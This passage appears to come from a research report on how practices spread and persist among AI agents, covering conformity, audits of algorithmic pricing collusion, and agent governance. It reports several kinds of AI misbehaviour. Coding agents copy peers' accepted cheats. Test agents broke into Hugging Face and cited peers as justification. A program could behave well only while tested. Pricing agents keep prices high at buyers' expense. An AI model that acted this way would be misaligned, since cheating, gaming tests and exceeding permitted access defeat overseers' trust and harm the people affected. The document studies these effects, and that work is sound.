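An investigator can test whether agents are copying one another by running the same agents alone and in groups of several sizes. If 18 of 30 agents also choose "mvp-game-loop" when each works alone, the cause is their similarity, and using more varied models or prompts might help. If the behaviour appears only in groups, changing what the agents can see of one another's work is a better remedy. The agents working alone need the same instructions as the groups, or the effect of an instruction like Vaid's acceptance rule will look like social influence.

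Real incidents rarely allow this comparison. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that one agent cited "peers doing it" in its reasoning as grounds to continue. Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to find the other agents' message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

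Seeding the opposite behaviour tests whether a pattern is entrenched. The investigator adds agents that always do the opposite, waits for the group to change, and then takes them out again. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, did this with groups of 50 agents choosing between two positions, A and B. At each step, one agent saw a list of the others' positions and chose its own, with no memory and no reward. Let *m* be the balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone holds B to 1 if everyone holds A. For almost all the models and topics, the chance that an agent chose A was close to

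P(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))].

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* is their own leaning towards A.

Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1. An agent that sees an even split chooses A 60% of the time. But if most of the group starts on B, the formula predicts that the share on B will settle at about 97%, because each agent keeps seeing a large majority for it. The group moves to A only if *h* is above about 0.27, where an agent that sees an even split would choose A at least 74% of the time.

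In the experiments, groups sometimes kept a new position after the stubborn agents who had introduced it left, and sometimes reverted. Groups running Google's Gemma 3 normally favoured "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 35 stubborn agents consistently chose the latter, the group adopted it and kept it after they left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's position only while they were present.

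De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned if it holds the position it would not have reached from an even start. Since their topics include cats versus dogs, a group can be misaligned in this sense without harming anyone.

Gradually replacing a group's members shows whether newcomers take up its practice. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had 12 agents play in groups of four, deciding each round how many tokens to pay into a common fund. Each token cost the contributor a net 0.6 and gave the other three a total of 1.2. The researchers then replaced four of the 12 with agents whose prompts told them to expect half the usual contribution. The gap between newcomers and old members nearly disappeared within five rounds if the original agents had already played 20, but part of it remained if they had played only ten.

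Cheating persisted less in a comparable test, in which Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. But when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

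Cheating can persist when new agents inherit the code itself. Hu and colleagues passed code along a chain of new agents, and only the first received work directly from the original cheater. Across all tasks, the share of cheats gradually fell as honest solutions accumulated. On hard tasks, where honest solutions were scarce, cheating sometimes persisted, and with one model it increased after the original cheater had left. A replacement test should therefore give new agents the same records they would inherit in practice.

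### Artificial social facts

The sociologist Émile Durkheim used the term "social fact" for a collective pattern, such as a language or a custom, that exists outside any individual and constrains what individuals do. *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (Bülbül, 2026) proposes the concept of an "artificial social fact", a pattern that arises from repeated interactions among artificial agents, cannot be reduced to any one agent's behaviour, and can then shape what other agents do.

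The Llama groups' preference for M fits this definition well. The branch name probably doesn't fit it, because it needed no interaction. Cheating is borderline, since agents copy it from one another but a few also cheat alone. The concept is useful for identifying patterns that tests of single agents will miss, but not for judging whether they are desirable.

Bülbül warns against assuming that an agent that writes "I trust you" means what a person would mean. Words such as "conformity" and "permission" can mislead in the same way. Vaid's agents often cited the acceptance as their reason for copying. These explanations are no more reliable than the pricing agents' notes, so Vaid relies more on the experiments that changed only the label.

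Vaid also used a detector trained on a small open model's internal activity to test whether agents registered seeing a cheat accepted as permission to cheat. The scale ran from 0, for agents working alone, to 1, for agents told that cheating was allowed. Agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that the label itself registered as permission.

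Asking agents about their expectations may also change how they behave. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that the same cooperation can come from shared expectations, incentives or imitation. To tell these apart, they asked each agent every round what others typically contributed and what one ought to contribute. The answers helped predict how agents would adjust, though the researchers caution that they are not direct evidence of anything inside the model. The agents also saw their earlier answers when deciding how much to contribute, and in all four model families they contributed more than agents that were not asked.

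## When the benefits of a practice explain its survival

Calling a pattern a social fact doesn't explain why it lasts. Many sociologists have argued that a practice survives because it is useful. For example, a festival brings a scattered group together, or a rule settles quarrels before they turn violent. This is called a functional explanation.

If such explanations were generally sound, the survival of any stable pattern among AI systems would be a sign that it was doing some good. Sociologists argued over this inference for decades, and most now distrust it. Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, report that sociologists learn to be suspicious of functional arguments, yet many still make them without calling them functional. The dispute produced fairly exact conditions under which a benefit explains why a practice survives, and they don't require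 that everyone benefit.

### Society as an organism

Talcott Parsons, whose approach dominated sociology in the 1950s, based his idea of function on living things. A warm-blooded animal has mechanisms that reduce heat loss or produce more heat when the weather turns cold, and he called this their "function". He thought societies regulate themselves in a similar way. People absorb norms and values as they grow up, and when something disturbs the social order, other mechanisms restore it.

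Critics complained that this picture ignored history and couldn't explain change. They also thought it tacitly endorsed whatever existed. If every organ helps to keep an animal alive, removing one is dangerous, so a sociologist who takes the comparison seriously will be wary of reforming any institution.

The comparison is weakest where it supports this caution. Jackson (2002), in *Functional explanation in economics*, points out that even the most fundamental social changes are rarely, if ever, as sudden and final as the death of an animal. Without a comparable death, it is hard to say what an institution is keeping alive. Saying that institutions exist in order to reproduce themselves is close to saying that they exist because they exist. A market also has no boundary like an animal's skin to settle what belongs to it, and we can describe the four pricing programs as a smoothly working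 system only if we leave out the buyers.

Some Marxist theories use the same comparison, with capitalism as the organism that the state and every other institution work to keep alive. Their conclusion is hostile to capitalism instead of approving, but it depends on the same unsupported assumption that everything serves the system.

### Merton's corrections

The sociologist Robert Merton wanted to keep functional analysis and drop the organism. He rejected three assumptions that his colleagues were making:

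- **Functional unity:** the parts of a society are so well integrated that a practice serves the whole.
- **Functional universality:** every lasting practice has some useful function.
- **Indispensability:** nothing else could do what the practice does.

Merton thought researchers should determine how well integrated a society is. He also argued against treating a practice as indispensable, because different practices can do the same job. Elwell's *Merton on Structural Functionalism* gives the example of American marriage, which is based on romantic love but could be based on parents' choices or economic alliances. Comparing these alternatives with the existing practice helps identify who gains and who loses from it.

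In the groups of Llama agents that settled on the letter M, every agent benefited from sharing a letter, but would have benefited just as much if the letter had been Q. The benefit can therefore explain why a group shared a letter, but not why that letter was M.

Merton's most important correction was to ask who benefits from a practice. *Manifest and Latent Functions* (Merton, 1957) defines functions as consequences that help a "specified unit" to adapt or adjust. The unit may be a person, a subgroup or a whole social system, so one practice can be functional for one group and dysfunctional for another. In the four-seller market, a rise from the competitive price to the monopoly price is functional for the sellers and dysfunctional for the buyers.

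Merton's idea of dysfunction doesn't quite fit this case. He held that dysfunctions lessen a system's adjustment and so create pressure for change, which describes a wave of strikes better than it describes overpriced coffee. Buyers who pay too much put no strain on the sellers' arrangement, and many may not know they are overpaying. If harm counted only when it strained the system, this overcharging would not count, so harm to a named unit has to be enough to make a practice dysfunctional.

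Merton also distinguished manifest functions, the consequences of a practice that participants intend and recognise, from latent functions, which they neither intend nor recognise. The Hopi people of the American Southwest held ceremonies to bring rain. Meteorologists agree that the ceremonies don't produce rain, but they may persist because they regularly bring scattered members of the group together and strengthen their sense of belonging. Merton objected that calling the ceremonies superstition disparages the behaviour without explaining it.

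The distinction is a reason for investigators to measure more than what a practice is supposed to do. Merton's example is a study of factory lighting at Western Electric, in which researchers spent about two and a half years looking for a relation between light and output. Output rose even in the comparison group, whose lighting they had not changed. They did not examine until later how taking part in an experiment had changed the workers' relations with one another and with those in charge. A firm that evaluates a pricing program only by the firm's own margin could similarly overlook the program's effects on rivals' prices.

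Merton proposed, as a provisional assumption, that widespread and lasting practices have a "net balance" of good consequences over bad. Checking this requires adding up gains and losses that fall on different people, and he gave no way to do that. When the practice is a price, they can be added up in money, though the total still depends on whose standpoint one takes. Many other cases have no common unit, as when a strong sense of belonging has to be weighed against failed harvests.

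The assumption also puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. An investigator who adopts it presumes that a lasting price does more good than harm, and has to find evidence to the contrary. Merton set out to correct a stronger version of this thinking.

### Elster's five conditions

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, thought that Merton had left out the most important step. Even if a ceremony does bring people together, it may not survive for that reason. In 1983 Elster set out what a valid explanation would need. In the version that Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa reproduce, a function F for a group Z explains a practice X only if all of these hold:

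1. X produces F.
2. F is good for Z.
3. The people who carry out X don't intend F.
4. The members of Z don't recognise F, or at least don't realise that X produces it.
5. F keeps X going, through a chain of causes that passes through Z.

The fifth condition is the feedback loop. Elster complained that sociologists usually assumed it instead of demonstrating it. Merton's account of the Hopi ceremony makes the benefit plausible but doesn't show how the benefit keeps the ceremony going. Families that meet there might come to rely on one another and therefore help to organise the next ceremony, but someone would have to find out whether they do.

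An essay by Elster in *Analytical Marxism* (edited by Roemer, 1986) explains why it matters how a benefit sustains a practice. The benefit may be an accident, or a third factor may cause both the practice and the benefit. Elster takes an example from the historian Paul Veyne. In the ancient world, poor subjects were resigned to their position, which was useful to their rulers. In Veyne's account, they were resigned because severe inequality led them to adjust their beliefs to what they couldn't change, not because their resignation helped the rulers. The same inequality also made their resignation useful to the rulers.

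A loop can also be missing because the people who benefit as a group don't decide as a group. Some Marxists explained labour-saving inventions by capitalists' interest in keeping wages down. Elster replies that "capital" is only shorthand for many individual capitalists, and nobody has suggested that they choose the direction of invention together.

Similarly, the sellers' joint gain from charging the monopoly price doesn't explain why they charge it, because each could earn more for a round by undercutting the others. An explanation has to show why each seller decides not to undercut.

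Not all five conditions should be kept. Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call it "an enormous mistake" to insist that nobody intends or recognises the benefit. Few practices can go on for years without anyone noticing what they achieve. Merton himself analysed corrupt political organisations that provided services to their neighbourhoods, and the people running them knew what they were doing. It is also hard to disprove a claim that a practice has a benefit if that benefit is hidden by definition.

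Jackson distinguishes three levels of knowledge about a practice's benefit: people may intend it from the start, notice it later and then keep the practice on purpose, or never notice it. Elster's conditions cover only the last case. When people intend the benefit from the start, their purposes are usually enough to explain the practice, and talk of functions adds little. The second case is the most useful for software, because firms often buy software for one reason and keep it for another.

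Dropping the third and fourth conditions leaves a simpler test. The practice must produce the benefit, the benefit must go to a named group, and the benefit must lead that group to keep the practice going.

Biologists can often skip the search for a particular feedback loop, because natural selection provides a general one. Elster doubts that social scientists can do the same, because social conditions usually change too fast for institutions to catch up. This objection is weaker for software, but it still applies. Language models that settle within a few dozen rounds might keep pace with a slowly changing market. Q-learning programs take so long to settle that costs and demand could change many times in the meantime.

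### Evidence without a mechanism

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended Marx's theory of history, thought Elster was asking for too much. He replied in 1982, and the Spanish translation of his reply is Cohen (1986), *Réplica a "marxismo funcionalismo y teoría de juegos" de Elster*.

Cohen begins with the puzzle that a practice must exist before it can cause a benefit, so neither the benefit nor the fact that the practice caused it can have brought the practice about. His solution is that the practice arose because the situation was such that it *would* cause the benefit. That fact about the situation can hold before the practice exists.

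He calls a general statement of this kind a consequence law and writes it roughly as

(E → F) → E.

In words, an event of type E occurs whenever one would bring about an event of type F. For example, a shop would come to use a pricing program whenever one would raise its profit.

Cohen holds that enough varied cases can support such a law before anyone knows how it works. Suppose guests at a country house find one of their party dead after dinner and suspect the food. They could open the body and look for poison, or they could find out what everyone ate and who else fell ill. Either method can provide good evidence. In Cohen's view, naturalists before Darwin had seen so many well-adapted animals that they were similarly justified in believing that useful traits exist because they are useful. They could believe, for example, that giraffes had long necks because long necks helped them feed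 on acacia leaves, even if nobody yet knew how usefulness could lengthen a neck.

Elster eventually conceded a good deal, writing of Cohen's proposal that "on the level of principle it is hard to fault it". His remaining objections are practical. Capitalism seems to have arisen only once, which is too few cases to establish a law. "Beneficial" is vague, and it can be very difficult to show that an arrangement is the best available. Elster also thinks that researchers will learn more by looking for a mechanism than by collecting further cases.

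Cohen agrees that Marxists had not established their functional explanations. Many who described the state as the protector of capitalism never said what evidence would count against their view. They took government help for employers as confirmation, and when a government paid for welfare or gave trade unions legal protection, they found some indirect way in which this helped employers too. Cohen also insists that a practice can benefit a group without existing for that reason, a possibility that careless writers overlook.

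Cohen's method suits pricing software better than it suits the history of capitalism, because there are thousands of shops to compare, some that use the software and some that don't. The danger of a third factor remains. Suppose an investigator surveys 200 shops and can tell which of them a pricing program would help.

| Shops using a program | Where it would raise profit | Where it would not |
|---|---|---|
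| Large shops | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 |
| Small shops | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| All shops | 78 of 100 | 27 of 100 |

The pattern in the bottom row comes entirely from shop size, though it looks like strong support for the law. Among large shops, 95% use a program whether or not it would help, as do 10% of small shops. Perhaps large shops have staff who buy software routinely. The extra profit doesn't explain any of the use here.

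Cohen reasonably replies that the same danger arises with ordinary causal laws, and that researchers can test for third factors in both cases. In this example, they would compare shops of the same size. A vendor could run a better test by giving randomly chosen shops a version that earns more and comparing their renewal rate with that of the other shops.

By that stage, though, the investigator is testing one link of Elster's loop, so the two positions differ less in practice than in theory. Elster describes how a functional explanation can improve gradually, with social mobility as his example. Suppose mobility makes a country prosperous, prosperity makes people accept the regime, and they then try to rise within it instead of overthrowing it, which produces more mobility. A researcher may start with only the regularity between mobility and prosperity and add the links one at a time until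 the causal explanation is complete. Schwartz, in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, even concludes that Elster's emphasis on mechanisms is a better basis for defending functional explanation than Cohen's laws.

### Surviving a challenge

A benefit might also help explain a practice's survival even if it has had no effect so far. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a function can explain why a practice is resilient even if it doesn't explain how the practice arose. Pettit (2000) adds that admirers of rational-choice theory, which explains behaviour by people's preferences and expectations, can't easily reject this, because they need explanations of resilience too if they want to explain social patterns well beyond economic life.

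Suppose a shop's pricing program came free with its till software, and nobody has ever checked whether it raises profit or considered stopping it. The program's effect on profit explains neither why the shop got it nor why it is still running. But if a new manager switched it off, profit would fall, someone would notice, and the shop would switch it on again. The benefit therefore explains why the program would survive an attempt to remove it.

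This is close to what it means for a pattern to be entrenched. Testing for it requires a disturbance, such as a system failure that takes the program offline for a week or a deliberate trial in a few branches. Without one, a statement about what the shop would do is only a guess, and someone could make the same guess about almost any practice.

The claim becomes more definite when we specify who would notice the change, how soon, and what they could do about it. In a market with high prices, sellers are better placed than buyers to notice and respond. If the pricing program failed and prices fell for a week, each firm would see the loss in its accounts and could act at once. Buyers would have paid less, perhaps without knowing why, and couldn't keep the program switched off.

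### Why it is there and how it works

Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa think much of the confusion comes from using "function" to mean two things. The *proper function* of a practice is the effect that explains why the practice exists. To establish it, a researcher needs a history of selection in which people copied the practice, or kept it over others, because of that effect. The *role function* of a practice is what it contributes to some larger system now, whatever its history. A knife used to tighten screws has the role function of a screwdriver, but knives don't exist because they can tighten screws.

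A thing's role function depends on which system the observer chooses to study. The heart's role in circulation is to pump blood, but the sound it makes also has a role in a doctor's diagnosis. Durkheim argued in 1895 that sociologists should investigate the cause of a social phenomenon separately from its function.

The difference matters for high prices. A rival's readiness to punish price cuts has a role function because it helps explain how the price holds from one round to the next. This doesn't show that the firm installed or kept the program for that behaviour. A regulator may need to know both how the price holds and why firms chose their programs, since changing how programs react is a different remedy from changing which programs firms buy.

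Having a proper function does not show that a practice is desirable. Breeders gave bulldogs flat faces because people liked the look, though flat faces do nothing to help the dogs survive. Organisations adopt procedures that make them look respectable to funders and recruits, whether or not the procedures improve their work. Some organisations have their current form because a conqueror imposed it. Each of these spread because it satisfied somebody, but not necessarily the people or animals that live with it.

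Harmful practices can also spread without having a proper function of their own. Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa discuss Henrich and McElreath's work on why people copy successful people. Neighbours often can't tell which of a farmer's habits led to good harvests, so they copy how the farmer tends the fields, cooks and makes sacrifices to the spirits. Copying is useful on average, but it spreads useless or harmful habits along with the useful ones. Something similar may happen when coding agents read their teammates' accepted work. Reading it probably helps with most problems, but in Vaid's experiments it also spread cheating.

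Finally, a practice can outlast its function. If a firm kept its program because it saved staff time, and a later change of systems removed that saving, the program may stay in place from habit. The old benefit would explain how the program became established but would no longer keep it in place, and removing it could be easy.

### A harm with a complete explanation

None of these writers discussed pricing programs, so applying their conditions to such programs goes beyond their claims. Suppose the four sellers in the coffee market set prices by hand at the competitive level of 1.331, and each earns 0.0815 a round. All four then subscribe to pricing programs for a year, mainly to save their staff work, and the price settles at 2.054. When the subscriptions come up for renewal, each manager sees that the shop now earns 0.2011 a round, about two and a half times as much as before, and renews.

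Take the practice to be one shop's use of its program, the function to be higher profit, and the group to be the firm.

In this example, the program produces the profit, and the profit is good for the firm. A real manager would find it harder to establish that the program was the cause, because profit might have risen anyway in a good year and because the gain depends on what the rivals' programs are doing. The explanation would now fail the strict version of Elster's conditions, since the manager knows that the program raised profit. But the manager didn't buy the program for that reason, so this is Jackson's intermediate case, in which people notice a benefit and then keep the practice on purpose. The explanation passes if we remove the conditions about ignorance.

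The program leads to a higher price, which brings more profit. The manager renews the program because of that profit, so it keeps running. Someone could check each step of this loop in the firm's records.

Nobody consults the buyers about renewing the program, although they lose more than the sellers gain. Buyers can influence the decision only by buying less, and the profit that sellers lose when some buyers give up coffee is small compared with the extra money the others pay. That extra money is most of the harm to buyers, but it also persuades the managers to renew, so they have more reason to keep the program when the remaining buyers overpay by more.

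So a functional explanation can be complete and still describe a harm. Suppose the program had instead predicted demand better, reduced waste and allowed the shop to charge less. Profit would still have risen, the manager would still have renewed the program, and the loop would have looked the same from inside the firm. Finding the loop shows that the program survives because it benefits the firm, but not how it affects everyone else.

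The loop can also work when the price is not an equilibrium. The manager compares this year's profit with last year's, not with the best profit the shop could have made. Most of the Q-learning sellers that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested could have earned more with a better plan. A program with that flaw would still pass the manager's comparison easily, and the shop might renew it for years. Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa note that selection often keeps practices that are only good enough.

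Tracing the loop helps in choosing a remedy because it identifies the events that would have to change. A reliable penalty of more than about 0.12 a round would cancel the firm's extra profit and remove the manager's reason to renew. A report on the buyers' losses would not change the manager's decision unless the manager cared about those losses or feared that a regulator might act.

It also helps to test claims that a practice serves the people it affects. A vendor might say that firms keep pricing programs because customers appreciate steady prices. This is a different functional explanation, in which customers are the group that benefits, so the feedback loop must pass through them. Customers would have to notice the steady prices and reward them, for instance by returning more often, and the firm would have to renew the program for that reason. If shops with steady prices keep no more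 of their customers than shops with changing prices, the vendor's explanation fails, even if customers say they like steady prices.

### Designing agent societies from Parsons's list

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) uses Parsons's theory as a plan for organising AI agents. It starts from four things that Parsons thought every viable social system must do: secure resources (adaptation), set and pursue common goals (goal attainment), coordinate its members and settle their conflicts (integration), and preserve its values over time (latency). The initials give the scheme its name, AGIL.

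Each of the four areas has to perform the same four tasks internally, which gives sixteen cells. Ruan assigns an institution to each cell. For example, courts and other bodies that interpret rules go in one, and education in another. Dividing each cell into four produces a checklist of 64 items.

Ruan applied the checklist to OpenClaw, software for running one's own AI agents on the internet, and to the services around it. These include Moltbook, a social network for agents with more than 770,000 registered accounts, of which about 90,700 were active when researchers studied it. Based on public evidence, at most 19% of the items were present, though the estimate ranged from 17% to 30% under different assumptions. The ecosystem had some technical infrastructure, almost no working government, and nothing connecting its institutions to one another. Ruan recommends building the missing institutions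 soon, while the agents' habits are still easy to change.

This has some value as a checklist. Engineers concentrating on payments and messages could easily forget to provide a way to appeal a decision. Ruan also points to real failures around OpenClaw, including a breach that exposed 1.5 million access tokens and the discovery of 1,184 malicious add-ons, and treats them as symptoms of missing institutions. They may be, but ordinary security mistakes would also explain them, and Ruan has no similar network with those institutions for comparison.

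Merton's objections to Parsons apply to the score. A low figure indicates a problem only if an agent society needs all 64 items and nothing else can perform their functions. Human courts, app stores and the companies that run the models might already perform some of them. OpenClaw had more than two million monthly users at the time, so it was able to operate with four fifths of the list missing. Ruan answers that OpenClaw is not yet a social system in Parsons's full sense. But if a network that lacks the required functions doesn't count as a social system, no network can ever be evidence against the requirement.

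Ruan does address one of the old criticisms. Parsons assumed that the parts of a society tend to fit together, but agents that deceive and exploit one another may not. Ruan therefore offers the scheme as a "design specification", not a prediction of how agents will behave, and would rely on penalties and cryptography to enforce the rules. This is a sensible retreat, but it gives up Parsons's self-regulation and keeps only the list. Order then depends mostly on enforcement, which doesn't need the list. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, a monitor sharply reduced market division by imposing fines, without a set of sixteen institutions.

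The companion proposal, Ruan (2026), *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, describes how the corrections would work. A charter defines deviant behaviour. Enforcement agents examine the records and impose sanctions. A political body changes the rules so that other agents can't repeat the offence, and the offender loses money it deposited as a guarantee.

This is a feedback loop by design, and Ruan compares the underlying idea to a thermostat, in which the chosen temperature directs the furnace. A thermostat holds a room at 10 degrees as reliably as at 20, and it should worry a designer that this procedure could likewise enforce a harmful rule. If sellers wrote the charter and defined undercutting as deviant, the same procedure would detect price cuts, punish them and warn the other agents against them.

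A cartel could satisfy all four of Parsons's requirements, so they give us no grounds for calling it a failure. It obtains resources from its customers, pursues a common goal, disciplines members who undercut, and teaches newcomers the agreed price. Ruan wants agent societies to keep humans in control and able to correct mistakes, and proposes taxes against monopoly. These aims are reasonable, but they come from Ruan's view of what the society is for, and the AGIL scheme is equally compatible with other aims. Ruan acknowledges that more theory is needed on when participants ought to accept the system's decisions as legitimate.

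Ruan works at the NetX Foundation, and the companion proposal would run on NetX's blockchain, with its own token for deposits and penalties. Its case study, a financial settlement across several countries, is a worked design and not a trial. A useful trial would run the same agents with and without the proposed institutions and measure the effects on people outside the system, such as the buyers who pay the agents' prices, rather than count how many institutions exist.

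## Auditing a seller's record for missed profit

A monitor that fines sellers for colluding must tell collusive prices from competitive ones. The price alone isn't enough, because 2.054 could be competitive for sellers with high costs. Retraining a seller's program or forcing it to cut its price would help, but an outside investigator can seldom do either. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose judging a seller by its record of prices and sales. A seller fails the audit if it kept passing up the chance to earn more by charging a different price.

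Auditing a seller's record has practical advantages over examining its program. Reading source code takes experts, may expose trade secrets and reveals little about how a neural network behaves. A regulator could run the program in simulated markets, but no simulation covers every situation the program will face in use, and a program could behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. An auditor who works from the record also doesn't need to find out what anyone at the firm intended.

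### Two measures of regret

Regret, in this field, is the average profit per round that a seller missed. Let uₜ(p) be the profit the seller would have made in round t at price p, with its rivals' prices for that round unchanged, and let pₜ be the price it charged. Over T rounds, best-in-hindsight regret compares the seller's profit with that of the best single price:

max over p of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(p) − uₜ(pₜ)].

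Calibrated regret compares it with the best replacement rule σ, which names one substitute for each price the seller used:

max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)].

For example, if a seller charged 1.60 on some days and 2.00 on others, the rule might replace 1.60 with 1.50 and 2.00 with 1.70. A rule may also replace every price with the same one, so calibrated regret is always at least as large as regret measured against the best single price.

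Hartline, Long and Zhang show why the difference matters with an example of two sellers whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Buyers value each product at anything from 0 to 1, and the competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 2 charges 0.66 instead. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, so it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. The demand model gives these profits for Seller 1:

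| Seller 1's prices | Profit per round |
|---|---|
| 0.30 to low-value buyers, 0.66 to the rest (what it did) | 0.1780 |
| 0.52 to everyone (the best single price) | 0.1773 |
| 0.30 to low-value buyers, 0.52 to the rest (the best replacement) | 0.1973 |

No single price charged in every round would have earned Seller 1 more, so it would pass a best-in-hindsight regret test. But it would have earned more by charging 0.52 in the rounds when it charged 0.66. Its calibrated regret is 0.019, more than a tenth of its profit, because it held back from competing with Seller 2 for the better customers.

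Low calibrated regret means that each price the seller charged was close to the most profitable choice for the conditions in which the seller charged it. Hartline and colleagues treat this as enough to clear a seller of collusion, since a colluding seller charges more than is in its own interest given its rivals' prices. Any seller can meet the standard, whatever its rivals do, by using existing learning methods that guarantee low calibrated regret. The standard also allows prices to move together for innocent reasons, as when every hotel in a business district charges more during the week.

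If all sellers have low calibrated regret, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the single-round game, in which prices may be linked across sellers but no seller could gain by systematically replacing one of its prices with another.

### The four sellers under audit

Suppose all four sellers in the coffee market keep their price at 2.054. One of them could have earned 0.154 more a round at the best undercutting price. That seller used only one price, so both kinds of regret equal 0.154, and it fails the audit if the limit is lower than that. If all four charge 1.331, none of them could have earned more at any other price. Their regret is zero, and they pass if their records contain enough information.

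This calculation ignores what rivals would have done next. A seller that kept its price at 2.054 because a cut would start a price war has the same regret as one that never noticed it could gain from a cut. Retraining would distinguish the two. The audit can detect that a seller isn't competing, but it doesn't establish why.

The audit deliberately leaves out how rivals would have responded to a different price. Another measure, policy regret, compares a seller's profit with what it would have earned after rivals responded to the change. A program that minimises policy regret may learn that high prices are profitable because rivals punish price cuts, and Hartline, Long and Zhang consider such programs a problem for pricing.

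### What the auditor does with the record

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, improved the procedure. For each round, the seller supplies the price it charged, the quantity it sold, and the probabilities with which its program chose among the available prices. The regulator sets a range of plausible costs and a target level of regret, r. The auditor then does four things:

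1. Estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices.
2. Find the best replacement for each price the seller used, and add up the gains.
3. Repeat this for every cost in the plausible range, and keep the lowest result.
4. Add a margin of error, and pass the seller if the total is at most 2r.

The first step relies on the program's random choices of price. Suppose a program charges 1.60 in a random 5% of rounds while its rivals stay at 2.054, and 59% of buyers choose it in those rounds. The auditor enters 0.59/0.05 = 11.8 for each of those rounds and zero for every other round. The average over all rounds is then 0.59, the correct share of buyers at 1.60.

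In the 2024 version, the program had to give every price some chance of being chosen in every round. A seller could comply by occasionally picking a price at random. With 15 prices and a 0.1% chance for each, the seller would do this in 1.5% of rounds. But shops may have reasons to avoid certain prices, such as 3.00 when they prefer 2.99.

The refined version lets sellers avoid some prices, but the auditor then assumes the worst about those prices. Sales don't rise when a price goes up, so an untried price can't have brought more sales than the next lower price the seller tried. The auditor assumes it would have brought exactly as many or, if the seller tried nothing lower, that every buyer would have bought. The result is pessimistic regret, the highest regret that fits the record.

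A competitive seller can fail the audit for this reason. Suppose it charged 1.331 in every round. Its true regret is zero, but the auditor has to assume that every buyer would have chosen it at 1.30, for a profit of 0.30 instead of 0.0815. Its pessimistic regret is therefore at least 0.22, higher than the true regret of a seller at the monopoly price. Hartline and colleagues accept this because they put the burden of proof on the seller. They also prove that no method can be more lenient with the same data and still reliably fail sellers with high regret.

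The audit needs a great deal of data. The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable verdict is

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/π + 1)²,

where k is the number of prices, P is the highest of them, α is the accepted chance of error, and π is the smallest probability the program gives to any price it uses. With that much data, a seller whose pessimistic regret is at most r will almost certainly pass, and one whose pessimistic regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost will almost certainly fail. In between, the result could go either way.

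The formula gives about 33 billion rounds for 15 prices up to 2.10, a 5% chance of error, a π of 1% and an r of 0.075, which is just strict enough to fail a seller at 2.054. A program that changed its price every minute would need more than 60,000 years to complete them.

In practice the estimates may be accurate much sooner, but the margin of error in the fourth step comes from the same mathematics. The 2025 paper includes a simulation with 19 prices and a million rounds. At 95% confidence, the margin would be about 150, although no price exceeds 0.95, so every seller would fail. The paper leaves the margin out and compares only the estimated regret with a threshold. It acknowledges that the audit needs a lot of data and recommends it for online markets with very frequent sales. Until someone finds a tighter bound, a regulator would have to choose between a guaranteed test that hardly any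 seller can pass and an estimate with no guarantee of accuracy.

A seller passes if its record is consistent with competition at some plausible cost. Failing means the seller hasn't shown this, which doesn't prove collusion. The language-model sellers that froze at 3.00 each missed about 0.51 in profit a round, so they would fail by a wide margin, although they earned less than they would have under competition. Hartline, Wang and Zhang don't consider such failures a serious problem, since a firm that wants profit has little reason to use a program that is bad at finding it.

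The verdict also applies only to the record, not the program. Suppose a firm secretly tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one, and gets the competitive one. The firm passes the audit, even if the auditor knows about the coin. The researchers prove that no auditor could do better from the record alone, because it doesn't show what the other program would have done.

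### High prices without a threat

One seller with low regret is not enough to keep prices competitive. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a market in which two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to supply. The cheaper seller gets every buyer, and the highest possible price is 1. If both sellers compete, the price falls almost to zero. In the proof, one seller, the learner, can use any program that guarantees low regret. The other seller draws its price at random from the same distribution in every round, so it never reacts to the learner and can't threaten it.

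Suppose the random seller's price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the learner charges p, it wins the buyers with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.50. The learner therefore settles near 0.50 and earns 0.25. The random seller wins when it draws a price below 0.50, and earns 0.125. Buyers pay 0.375 on average instead of almost nothing.

The random seller can earn more by drawing its price from a different distribution, in which the price exceeds p with probability v/p for every p between v and 1. The learner then earns v on average whichever price it picks in that range, so a tiny adjustment can make a price close to 1 its best choice. The random seller makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price, and earns v ln(1/v) on average. This is highest when v = 1/e, where each seller earns about 0.37 and buyers pay about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran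 and colleagues found the same values numerically with up to 200 price levels.

If the learner's program guarantees low calibrated regret, neither seller can gain noticeably by switching to another program, so the two programs are in equilibrium. Prices are high even though neither seller makes a threat and each program is the best reply to the other. Economists had generally thought that high prices require either a threat or a failure to optimise.

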